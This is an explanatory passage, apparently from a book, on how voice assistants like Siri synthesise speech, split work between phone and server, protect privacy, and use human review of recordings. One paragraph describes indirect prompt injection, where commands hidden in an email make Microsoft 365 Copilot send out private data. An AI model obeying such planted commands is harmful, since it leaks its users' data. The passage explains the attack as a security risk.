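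### Audio tokens from a foundation model

Apple calls its newest voices Siri Expressive Voices. *Memory Efficient Audio Synthesis with Decoupled Temporal Depth Diffusion Transformers* (Hwang, Yadla and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. Apple's largest on-device foundation model produces a series of audio tokens, using about 1 billion of its 20 billion parameters for this task. Each token is a position in a fixed list, as in the dictation system, but here the tokens are the model's output. They specify the speech only roughly, so a second network, called a detokenizer, adds the detail needed for good sound.

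#### Residual vector quantization

The detokenizer represents the detail of each short frame of sound using residual vector quantization. It approximates the detail with an entry from a short list, then approximates the remaining error with an entry from a second, finer list, and so on.

The method works on long lists of numbers, but a single number is enough to show the idea. To store 6.8, we could use three lists of four entries each.

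| List | Entries | Value to match | Closest entry | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 6.8 | 8 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.375, −0.125, 0.125, 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.375 | −0.075 |

The chosen entries add up to 6.875, which is close to 6.8. The lists contain only 12 entries, but these can be combined in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways.

Apple's research version uses six lists, or levels, and 25 frames per second at 1,500 bits per second, which gives 60 bits per frame. If the levels share these equally, each gets 10 bits, enough to choose among 1,024 entries. Six such lists hold 6,144 entries in total, which can be combined in about 10¹⁸ ways, far more than any single list could hold.

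#### The three parts of the detokenizer

The encoder uses the audio tokens from the foundation model to determine what each moment of speech should sound like. It also takes in the next six tokens, which cover 240 milliseconds, because speakers shape each sound partly in preparation for the next one. In Apple's tests, adding this look-ahead reduced the prediction error more than any other change.

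The temporal decoder moves through the speech frame by frame. It combines the encoder's output with an average of the entries chosen for the previous frame, so each frame continues smoothly from the last.

The depth decoder works within a single frame. It picks an entry for level 1, uses that choice to pick one for level 2, and continues to the last level. Predicting all the levels at once gave much worse results, because the right correction at level 2 depends on the error left by level 1. The same small network handles every level and receives a signal showing which level it is on. This uses less memory than separate parameters for each level.

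On an Apple device, the detokenizer takes about 10 milliseconds to produce every 160 milliseconds of sound. It uses about 21 MB of working memory and 329 MB of storage. These figures don't include the foundation model, which has to produce the tokens first, so they don't measure how long a user waits for an answer.

The working memory stays the same however long Siri speaks, because the network uses only a fixed stretch of recent speech. Hwang and colleagues compared the research version with an ordinary transformer, a network whose memory use grows with the length of the audio, on the same server chip. For 320 seconds of speech, the research version took 39 seconds and used 1.1 GB of memory, while the transformer took 800 seconds and used 33 GB. But for 20 seconds of speech, the transformer was three times as fast, and most of Siri's replies are probably shorter than that. For everyday requests,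 the design's main benefit is therefore that it leaves memory free for the foundation model.

The research version has six levels and uses 25 frames per second. The version on people's devices has a different number of layers and levels, and a different frame rate and bit rate. The figures of 10 milliseconds and 21 MB are for the version on devices.

### What a score of 4.15 means

Researchers usually judge a synthetic voice by its mean opinion score. Listeners hear one recording at a time and rate it from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings. The wording of the scale varies. In the listening test in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a 4 meant generally natural speech that occasionally sounded slightly awkward or robotic, and a 5 meant speech nearly indistinguishable from a human voice.

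Apple has published scores from tests in 2021 and 2026.

| Test | System | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, American female voice | Unit selection | 3.70 |
| | Neural synthesis | 4.37 |
| | Human speech | 4.63 |
| 2026, overall | Previous production system | 3.87 |
| | Siri Expressive Voices | 4.15 |
| 2026, conversational speech | Previous production system | 3.82 |
| | Siri Expressive Voices | 4.24 |

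Apple describes the raters in the 2026 test only as human evaluators. Hwang and colleagues add that the ratings were crowd-sourced and covered assistant replies, conversation and navigation speech in five of Apple's voices. Neither account gives the number of raters or a margin of error.

How much we can conclude depends on the number of ratings. In 2021, at least 15 people rated each of 200 sentences, which put the margin of error for each synthetic voice below 0.04. If the 2026 test was similarly large, an improvement of 0.28 is far too big to be due to chance. But if each system received only 50 ratings, and individual ratings typically differed from the average by 0.9, the margin of error for the difference between systems would be about 0.35, and chance could explain the result. Apple probably collected many more ratings, but readers can't verify this.

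The apparent decline in Apple's voices, from 4.37 for a neural voice in 2021 to 4.15 for the new voices in 2026, is almost certainly misleading, because people's ratings depend on what else they hear in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, took recordings from 187 sources, most of them synthetic voices, and had new listeners rate smaller and smaller groups of the best ones. One system's score fell by 1.28 points when listeners heard it only among the top 11, five of which were recordings of real people. Listeners tend to use the whole scale, so they give low marks to the worst voice even in a good group.

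A system's scores also seem to fall as the technology improves. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the well-known system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. The tests differed in many ways, so better competitors may explain only part of the fall.

This also casts doubt on Apple's statement that a gain of 0.1 is highly noticeable. If the gap between two voices' scores depends on the other voices in the test, 0.1 points can't always represent the same audible difference. Asking people to compare the voices directly would be more informative. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes comparison tests in which listeners hear two samples and rate one against the other on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better).

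In Apple's 2026 results, listeners rated the new voices above the old ones, presumably under the same conditions, and the gain was largest for conversation. The results include no score for human speech, so they don't show how much room for improvement is left.

#### What the average leaves out

An average score can't show what is wrong with a voice. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) separates speech quality into ten dimensions, including intonation, speaking rate, word stress and whether the emotion suits the text. A voice could do well on the other nine and still sound cheerful when reading bad news.

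*Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, by Bailly, André and colleagues, argues that mean opinion scores, which average listeners' ratings, are no longer enough on their own to evaluate synthetic voices. When listeners rate isolated sentences, the best synthetic voices can be indistinguishable from human recordings, although closer comparisons still reveal weaknesses. The paper also questions using recordings as the standard. A person giving directions speaks up when a lorry passes and slows down when the listener looks confused, but a recording does neither. A synthetic voice could therefore match a recording perfectly and still be worse than a person at giving directions.

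To test the voice that reads back the message to Mum, a builder should play read-backs to people in a moving car, put the wrong name in some of them, and count how often people notice. This would estimate d, the share of mistakes users catch, in the earlier formula for when to ask for confirmation. A pleasant voice that people stop listening to could score well for naturalness but badly on this test.

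### Choosing a character

Besides making an assistant's voice clear and smooth, its developers have to decide whose voice it should resemble. For the American voice in iOS 11, Apple wanted an actor whose voice was pleasant, easy to understand and suited to "the personality of Siri". It considered hundreds of candidates before choosing a woman.

Critics say that giving a female voice to an assistant that takes orders reinforces the idea that women should do such work. In 2021, Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female voice by default and began asking them to choose a voice during set-up. This doesn't stop people from thinking of the assistant as a man or a woman. Research on conversational assistants has found that users give them a gender even when the companies say they have none.

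How well an assistant supports an accent depends partly on resources. Siri's expressive voices let users adjust pace (the speed of speech) and expressivity (emotion and emphasis). According to MacRumors' *Latest iOS 27 Beta Expands Siri AI Voice Customization* (2026), a test version in August offered these settings for seven American and four British voices. Each setting has five levels, as Mayo reports in *The new iOS 27 beta further expands Siri voice customization options*, so one voice can speak in 25 ways. When Engadget published *How to change Siri's voice*, the settings were not available for other English accents, such as Irish, or for other languages.

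The new voices also need recent hardware, such as an iPhone Air or iPhone 17 Pro. An iPhone 16 can run the rebuilt Siri but uses the older speech synthesis. Two people can therefore hear Siri give the same answer in voices of different quality, which may affect how capable they think it is.

An assistant's personality comes from both its words and its voice. One of Apple's sample recordings gives walking directions and ends with "That's our clue we're getting close." The words "our" and "we're" would present Siri as a companion on the walk in any voice. A company that wanted a less human assistant would have to change the script as well as the voice.

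Sounding as human as possible may not be the right goal for an assistant. Bailly and colleagues suggest judging some voices by how well they suit a machine or character instead. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), which studies the personality of AI agents, recommends telling users explicitly that they are dealing with a bot, because human-like features increase engagement but also encourage misplaced trust. But a flat, mechanical voice can be tiring to listen to, and this would most affect people who depend on speech because they cannot see the screen.

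### What a human-like voice changes

People generally prefer human-sounding voices to synthetic ones and often find them more credible, according to a survey of research cited in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026). The evidence is mixed on whether such voices also change what people do. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested both effects in an experiment on medical advice.

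The 81 participants each read eight descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. They then heard a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, that agreed with their choice in half the cases and contradicted it in the other half, and they chose again. The voice was expressive in four cases, with audible breaths and hesitations such as the German "ähm", and lower, slower and flat in the other four. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, and the wording for each diagnosis was the same in both voices.

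Participants rated the expressive voice as more human, warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent. They changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2 per cent of the time when the recommendation agreed. The voices did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds, how confident they became or how long they took.

This is fairly good evidence that the voice had little influence on confidence. Agreement raised confidence by about 1 point on a seven-point scale compared with contradiction, and this effect probably differed between the two voices by no more than about 0.3 points. The evidence on changes of diagnosis is weaker. Each voice delivered only 162 contradicting recommendations, so a real difference of ten percentage points could have gone undetected.

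The experiment has other limits. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, so the results may not apply to a voice people could mistake for a person's. The expressive voice also sounded more clearly female, which could explain some of its warmth. Most participants were under 35, many came from the researchers' own networks, and none were deciding about their own symptoms.

Other experiments have found larger effects. In a study by Waytz and colleagues, summarised in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features, including a name, a gender and a voice, so the voice may not have caused the difference. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite work by Dubiel and colleagues in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices even though the options stayed the same. The results may conflict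 because a voice matters more when people have little other information. In the diagnosis experiment, they had a list of symptoms and a stated reason for the recommendation.

Pauses, speaking rate and pitch also affect how confident a speaker seems, according to another study that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite. A person's hesitation often indicates how reliable the answer is. But builders may add an "um" to a synthetic voice just to make it sound natural, and the voice can sound firm even when the answer is wrong. Builders could make these signals useful by linking them to the model's measured accuracy, but spoken words such as "I'm not sure" would be clearer and easier to test.

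How human an assistant seems may depend more on what it says than on how it sounds. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Warmth and cognitive empathy (the apparent ability to work out what someone thinks or feels) predicted how human the model seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not how human the model seemed. The study wasn't specifically about voices, and a correlation doesn't show that warmth caused the trust. But the results fit the diagnosis experiment, where the expressive voice made the AI seem warmer but not more competent.

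Higher trust and more reliance can help when an assistant is usually right, because people who ignore it for sounding robotic will make worse decisions. But a voice could also make people accept wrong answers they would otherwise have questioned. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues couldn't test this because they didn't score any diagnosis as correct. To test it, researchers would need to play both right and wrong answers in each voice and count how often people accept each kind. If a voice raised acceptance of both equally, people would trust the assistant more but be no better at telling when it was wrong.

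## Choosing what runs on the device and what runs on servers

Each model in a voice assistant runs either on the user's own device or on a server in a data centre. A capable phone could handle the request to message Mum entirely by itself and send out only the finished message. A question about tonight's football results has to reach a server because the phone doesn't hold the answer. For most other requests, builders have a choice, and they weigh delay, battery, memory, quality, cost and privacy.

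### The trade-offs

A phone can start at once but produces text slowly. A server works faster, but the request first has to travel there. Roughly,

time to finish = time to start + tokens to produce ÷ tokens per second

Suppose, for illustration, that a phone starts responding after 0.3 seconds and produces 30 tokens per second, while a server starts after 1 second and produces 90. A 20-token call to the Messages app then takes about 1.0 seconds on the phone and 1.2 on the server, but a 300-token party invitation takes 10.3 seconds on the phone and 4.3 on the server. The two are equally fast at about 32 tokens. With a weak signal, the server may take much longer to start, or the phone may not reach it at all.

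A large model also drains the phone's battery and takes memory from open apps. Servers have more power and memory, but Apple pays for every request they handle. The customer pays for the phone's processor and electricity, so Apple has a financial reason as well as a privacy reason to process requests on the phone.

Larger models usually give better answers, and only servers have room for the largest. When Apple's in-house graders compared its current models with last year's, they preferred the new small on-device model on 45.6 per cent of prompts and the old one on 23.3 per cent. They preferred the new main server model on 64.7 per cent and the old one on 8.7 per cent. Neither comparison tested an on-device model against a server model, so the results don't show how much quality a user loses when a request stays on the phone.

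The privacy argument for the device is simple: a company can't store, leak or hand over a recording it never received.

### Two requests through the decision

In the rebuilt Siri, the system orchestrator picks the model based on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). In Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, described the goal as the best response with the least delay. Neither account gives the exact rule for this choice.

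"Text Mum I'll be ten minutes late" needs one action, one contact and a short output. All three favour the phone.

At Apple's developer conference in June, a presenter gave Siri a much harder job, according to Scientific American. The presenter asked for the World Cup schedule and then told Siri to plan a watch party for one of the matches. Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, suggested dishes from the two countries, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, and drafted an invitation with the menu. The phone can search the messages itself because the Spotlight index is on the device. Apple assigns this kind of planning and writing to its server models. Apple has said that the phone sends only data relevant to the request, so the server should receive the message about cookies but not the rest of the conversation.

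The orchestrator has to estimate how hard a request is before any model has tried to answer it, so it can pass on too few requests or too many. The same can happen with automatic handovers to ChatGPT.

### Apple's five models

In 2024, Apple had one language model for devices, with about 3 billion parameters, and a larger one for its own servers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained* (2026). The third generation has five models.

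| Model | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device (3 billion parameters) | General text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices (20 billion parameters, 1 to 4 billion active) | Expressive voices, dictation and other work with text, images and sound |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Most server requests, with an emphasis on speed |
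| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that require many actions |

Apple's graders were about 10 per cent more satisfied with Cloud Pro's text answers than with those of AFM 3 Cloud, and Cloud Pro did 14 per cent better on mathematics. The gain is modest for most questions, so it makes sense to reserve Cloud Pro, the more demanding model, for requests like the one about the watch party.

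#### What Google contributed

Apple and Google have described their partnership in different terms. In a joint statement in January, published by Google (2026), they said the next Apple models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June, Apple called the five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

Subramanya said Apple trained the four models designed for its chips on data it selected, then refined them using outputs from Google's strongest Gemini models. In this refinement method, called distillation, a large model answers many prompts and engineers train a smaller one to produce similar answers. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's abilities without containing any of its parameters, and can run without contacting the larger model.

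Craig Federighi said that Apple does not use the models Google offers its customers or any of Google's app code, and does not use Google Search as its source of knowledge. Asking Siri a question is therefore different from asking the Gemini app.

His denial does not rule out a version of Gemini made specially for Apple. Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest model derives from one with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which Google licensed to Apple for about $1 billion a year. Apple says all five models began from "a common initial foundation" but does not explain how much of it came from Google. The public statements show that Gemini shaped Apple's models, but not whether any of those models started from Gemini's parameters.

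The company that builds a model also isn't necessarily the one that runs it. Requests to Cloud Pro go to Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Apple and Google building the system that handles them together.

### A 20-billion-parameter model on a phone

A model normally has to sit in a phone's working memory, which the processor can read very quickly. Flash storage, where the phone keeps photos and apps, is much larger but slower. The space a model needs is

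number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 = number of bytes

Apple doesn't say how many bits per parameter the 20-billion-parameter model uses, so the table assumes 4 as an illustration. It also includes 2, which Apple used for its previous on-device model, according to the *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025).

| | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 billion parameters | 10 GB | 5 GB |
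| 4 billion active parameters | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| 1 billion active parameters | 0.5 GB | 0.25 GB |

These phones have 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. At 4 bits per parameter, the full model would leave 2 GB for the operating system, open apps and the model's calculations. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage and copies only part of it into memory.

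#### Why choosing parts for every token is slow

Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks called experts, and a small network picks a few of them for every token. This reduces computation, but all the experts have to be kept in fast memory because the next token may need different ones.

In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) ran such a model on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with the experts in flash storage. The model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with about 35 billion parameters, takes up roughly 20 GB. Each of its 40 layers uses 8 of 256 experts per token, so each token requires 320 experts, or about 566 MB. In one run, the phone produced 512 tokens in 314 seconds and requested 319 GB of expert weights. At two or three tokens per second, generating a spoken sentence of 20 tokens takes around 7 to 10 seconds.

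Keeping recently used experts in memory helps less than one might expect. With 512 MB set aside, the phone could hold 303 experts, but in the recorded runs the model used at least 312 others before it returned to the same one. Discarding the least recently used expert therefore removed each one shortly before it was needed again, and no requested expert was ever in memory. With room for 341 experts, 39 per cent of requests were for an expert already in memory. In the smaller space, discarding experts at random raised the share from zero to 19 per cent. This was one researcher's software, and better software could be faster, but the amount of data per token would remain a problem.

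#### Choosing once for each prompt

In Apple's design, the model picks a set of experts when it processes the prompt and reuses them for many tokens. The design builds on a method that Hou, Chen and colleagues tested at Apple in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025).

A small network with about 300 million parameters first reads the prompt and scores every unit in certain layers of the main model. Suppose a layer has six units with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and there is room for three. The system keeps the first, third and fifth. It can ignore all the weights into or out of the other three, which halves the layer. The result is an ordinary small model and runs as fast as one.

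The engineers trained both networks together. During training, they multiplied each unit that stayed in by a value between 0 and 1 instead of simply switching it on. The error then changed gradually as the scores changed, so the computer could use the slopes of the error to improve the scores as well as the weights.

| | Ordinary model, 3 billion | 9 billion cut to 3 billion per prompt | Full model, 9 billion |
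|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks, average score | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Planning the use of software tools | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| Carrying out the use of tools | 74.8 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |
| Seconds before the first token | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

The method recovers most of the larger model's advantage in programming, but only about a third of its advantage on open-ended instructions. The planning result is especially relevant to an assistant, which has to decide which actions to take and in what order. It is also the least certain result, because a version cut down from 12 billion parameters scored only 37.5.

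The timings come from server-type graphics chips with prompts of 4,000 tokens. Choosing and loading the parameters took 0.11 seconds on those chips, and a phone reading from flash would probably take longer. For example, loading 1 GB at 2 GB per second would add half a second per prompt on a phone. Loading that much for each of 40 tokens would add 20 seconds.

Apple's finished model differs from the research version in three ways. It combines the experts chosen for a prompt with shared experts that stay active for every request, so there is less to load. It also chooses experts again periodically while producing an answer, because parameters that suited the start of a long reply may not suit the end. Finally, Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each use. Dictation and speech synthesis use about 1 billion, so they take less memory than a harder task that needs 4 billion.

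By the same arithmetic, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters would take up 600 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is impractical on a phone regardless of the choice of experts.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

Even if an ordinary server is secure against outsiders, its owner's staff may be able to read the data it processes. With Private Cloud Compute, Apple tries to prevent such access by technical means, so that users don't have to rely on company rules alone.

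Before sending the watch-party request, the phone checks the servers' identity and configuration, according to Apple's guide for Mac users. This check is called attestation. In general, a chip in the server calculates a digital fingerprint of the installed software and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint. If the signature or fingerprint is wrong, the phone does not send the request. Otherwise, it encrypts the request so that only approved servers can decrypt it. The server works out the answer, returns it and keeps no copy.

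Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements:

- Stateless computation: the server uses personal data only to answer the request and retains none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the technology itself has to enforce the promises.
- No privileged runtime access: staff have no special way into a running server, even to repair it.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the system more broadly.
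- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check the software against the promises.

Google has a comparable system, Private AI Compute, but has taken a different approach to storage. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduces a protected memory that persists on the servers, so an assistant can use the same information across a user's devices.

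#### Apple's software in Google's buildings

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. For Cloud Pro, Apple needed the same protections on computers that another company owns and maintains.

The extension relies on confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the data in its memory encrypted and isolated so that the software managing the rest of the machine can't read it. Intel's processors and NVIDIA's graphics chips each protect the data they process in this way, and Google's Titan chip checks that the machine starts with the right software.

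Apple doesn't rely on these features alone, because attackers have sometimes bypassed them. The attestation for parts that could leak user data has to trace back to at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered one. Google runs the data centers, but Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

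Apple announced the extension in June and said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's and that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved.

#### What the promise covers

Apple (2026) promises that personal data in Private Cloud Compute is neither stored nor accessible to Apple "or anyone else". This promise covers the content of a request, but Apple may still collect the request's approximate size, the size of the response, the feature involved and the time it took, according to its privacy notice of September 2026. The company says it can't link this information to a user's account.

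The promise also doesn't cover everything called Siri. A July 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that Apple stores transcripts of users' interactions with Siri and may review some of them. A month earlier, Federighi had said that requests are "never stored". Most likely, he meant the new system and the notice described the Siri that people were still using. In the older system, Apple labels requests with a random identifier instead of the user's account (Apple, 2025), which hides the user's identity but not the content of the request.

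For some simple look-ups, Apple can hide the question from its servers. It uses a method called private information retrieval to find ready-made images that match what someone types. In one common form of the method, the phone sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the entry it wants and a 0 for every other entry. If the database holds 7, 4 and 9 and the phone wants the second entry, it sends 0, 1, 0 in encrypted form. The server calculates 7 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 9 × 0 without being able to decrypt the list or the result, and the phone decrypts the result, 4. The server has to process every entry, because skipping some would reveal which ones the phone didn't want, so the method suits look-ups better than conversations.

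No such system is free of mistakes. Apple paid an outside researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*).

Secure servers and on-device processing both leave assistants open to indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger hides a command in an email or web page that the assistant reads. The model may follow the command because it receives that content as part of the same text as the user's instructions. In 2025, the company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data when its user later asked about something else, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Any assistant that can both read and send messages has to guard against this kind of attack.

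### Amazon's change in 2025

Amazon, by contrast, moved processing off the device. From 2021, some Echo owners could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that processed the audio of their requests on the speaker. Amazon removed the option on 28 March 2025. SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device* reports that Amazon emailed the affected customers but made no public announcement.

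Amazon said in the email, quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, that it was adding generative AI features that depend on the processing power of its cloud. It also said that less than 0.03 per cent of customers had used the option.

That is fewer than 3 customers in 10,000, but it is weak evidence of how many people would want such a setting. UNB's *Amazon to end little-used echo privacy feature that prevented voice recording transfers* reports that the option existed on only three Echo models, and only for users in the United States with their device set to English. If Amazon counted all its Alexa customers, most of them could not have chosen it.

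Amazon's technical reason is sound for the new features, since a large language model would not fit on a speaker built for timers and music. But it doesn't explain why those speakers could no longer handle the requests they had been processing locally. Amazon probably didn't want to pay to maintain a second system for very few people.

Amazon applied the "Don't save recordings" setting to customers who took no action. Under this setting, recordings still go to Amazon, which promises not to keep them. The setting also disables Alexa's voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, according to Jackson (2025) in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*. The technology journalist Scharon Harding, quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, objected that people had to give up privacy to keep functions of devices they had already bought. *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon*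 advises against keeping any smart speaker in a room used for sensitive conversations, and notes that Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million in civil penalties in a case about Alexa recordings.

Apple and Amazon both now send some requests to servers and promise not to keep them. The main difference is that an iPhone checks the server's software before sending anything to Private Cloud Compute, while an Echo owner who picks "Don't save recordings" has to trust Amazon to keep its promise.

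### What a user can see

Siri's answer sounds the same whichever computer produced it. A long pause may suggest a server, but a busy phone can be slow too.

Siri's settings show whether the device processes speech itself. Users can also turn on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report under Privacy & Security, which lists requests sent to Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and to outside services such as ChatGPT. An earlier version of the report covered either the last 15 minutes or the last seven days and could be exported as a file that opens in any text editor, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.1*.

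This is more than most assistants offer, but few people are likely to use it. They have to know that the report exists, switch it on, export the file and understand it, all after the data has left the phone. Recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. heise's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found that an early version stayed empty for many users, for unclear reasons. Apple also doesn't promise in its description that the report will show whether a request went to Apple's data centres or Google's.

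Users who want to keep everything on the phone have no single setting for it. When an administrator asked for one, an Apple product manager replied in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that Apple provides no way to allow only the on-device features. Administrators can turn off individual features that may contact a server, but they must first identify them.

If Siri can still set a timer with Wi-Fi and mobile data turned off, the phone can handle that request alone. This test can't show whether the phone also handles it alone when it is connected.

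## Gathering, labelling and reviewing recordings

A server that deletes every request protects its users but leaves engineers without examples of what people really ask. Most models in a voice assistant also need a person or another program to supply the correct answer for each example.

### What each stage needs

| Stage | Examples | Labels | Common sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | The phrase in many voices and rooms, plus many hours of other sound | The speech sound in each frame, and whether anyone said the phrase | Early users, paid speakers, podcasts |
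| Speech recognition | Speech like that of future users | A transcript | Paid speakers, licensed collections, users' requests |
| Language understanding | Requests as text | The right action and its details | Developers' sample sentences, transcripts, synthetic requests |
| Speech synthesis | Many hours of clear speech | The text and its pronunciation | Actors in a studio |
| Foundation model | Text, images and sound | None for much of the training, then model answers and ratings | Public and licensed material, studies, synthetic data |

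Paid speakers usually read from a script, so the builder has the transcript before anyone speaks. Synthetic data is even cheaper, because a speech synthesiser can read "text Aoife" in a hundred voices and software can add kitchen noise. But if the synthesiser mispronounces Aoife, the recogniser learns the wrong sounds for the name.

### The first "Hey Siri" recordings

The detector's first training recordings came from users who said "Hey Siri" after pressing the button. Software transcribed the recordings, and staff checked only some of the transcripts. This saved a lot of work, but if the software often misheard people with a particular accent, some training examples would have had the wrong labels.

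Apple explains that these users also made poor test subjects, because they had a finger on the button, which put the microphone within arm's reach, and had no need to catch Siri's attention. Apple wanted the phrase to work across a room, so for its tests it had native speakers of each language record the phrase in a car, a bedroom, a restaurant and a kitchen, from both near and far. Apple could not use English recordings for every language, partly because the phrase differs. French speakers, for example, say "Dis Siri".

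The mix of training recordings also affects the network's output. A network that rarely meets a sound in training learns to give it a low probability, even if the sound is common in real use. Apple says it compensates for this. The usual method is

corrected score = network's probability ÷ share of that sound in the training data

Suppose 80 per cent of the training frames contain other speech and 1 per cent contain the start of the "s" in "Siri". For an unclear frame, the network gives "other speech" a probability of 0.6 and the "s" a probability of 0.03. Dividing each probability by that sound's share of the training frames gives corrected scores of 0.75 and 3, so the frame is good evidence for the "s".

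### Why builders want recordings from real use

Staged recordings contain only the situations that someone thought to stage. People reading from a script rarely change their mind mid-sentence or shout over the noise of a frying pan. They also don't say "No, I said Mum" after the assistant has offered to text Tom. Such corrections are valuable to developers because they identify a mistake and supply the right answer.

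Rare accents are also hard to capture in staged recordings. If one speaker in 1,000 has a certain accent and a builder recruits 300 people at random, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of them has it. The builder can recruit such speakers deliberately, but only after noticing that they are missing. Google gives languages and accents as its main reason for having people transcribe users' recordings.

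Recordings from real use also have gaps, notably the "Hey Siri" attempts that a phone misses and never records, so builders still need staged recordings.

### How human review works

#### Choosing the recordings

Until August 2019, reviewers checked less than 0.2 per cent of the audio from Siri requests, according to Apple's *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019). Google put its own share at around 0.2 per cent in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*.

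The chance that a reviewer will hear at least one of a user's requests grows with use. If a company picks one request in 500 at random for review, someone who makes 35 requests a week will almost certainly have at least one reviewed within a year. That person makes 1,820 requests a year, and the chance that the company picks none of them is 0.998¹⁸²⁰, or about 3 per cent. At half that sampling rate, the chance that it picks at least one would still be 84 per cent.

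The Flemish public broadcaster VRT NWS reported in *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* that Google's system passed on commands it had difficulty analysing, so the companies did not necessarily choose recordings at random. For each hour of paid work, difficult recordings improve a model more than randomly chosen ones. They can't be used to estimate how often the assistant fails, because they contain far more failures than everyday use does.

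#### Removing names

Google replaced the user's name with a serial number before review. Apple cut the link between a recording and its random identifier after six months. Alexa reviewers saw an account number, a first name and the device's serial number, but no address, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon reportedly has thousands of workers listening to Alexa chats*.

None of this removes what people say aloud. The Flemish journalists heard addresses in Google's recordings, found the people who lived there and played them the audio. One couple recognised their son and grandchild. Reviewers also had to look up the spelling of unfamiliar names and addresses on Google or Facebook, and in doing so often discovered who was speaking.

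#### Labelling and counting errors

Google's reviewers corrected automatic transcripts. They noted whether the voice belonged to a man, a woman or a child, and wrote down every cough. Google says it told them to transcribe only speech addressed to the assistant, not background conversations. A reviewer still has to hear a background conversation to know that it should be left out.

Apple's reviewers judged whether the user had meant to wake Siri, whether Siri had recognized the request correctly, and whether it had responded appropriately. Their judgments let engineers separate errors by stage.

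| Question | Recordings checked | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user mean to wake Siri? | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Did Siri hear the request correctly? | 960 | 48 | 5% |
| Did Siri respond appropriately? | 912 | 73 | 8% |

In this example, 839 of the 960 deliberate requests (87 per cent) succeed, and the biggest problem comes after speech recognition. The 4 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so a company that wants to detect a small improvement needs a much larger sample. Reviewers also make mistakes, so a careful builder has two people label some of the same recordings. If they disagree about 3 per cent of the words, a measured error rate of 4 per cent is weak evidence of how well the recogniser works.

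### What became public in 2019

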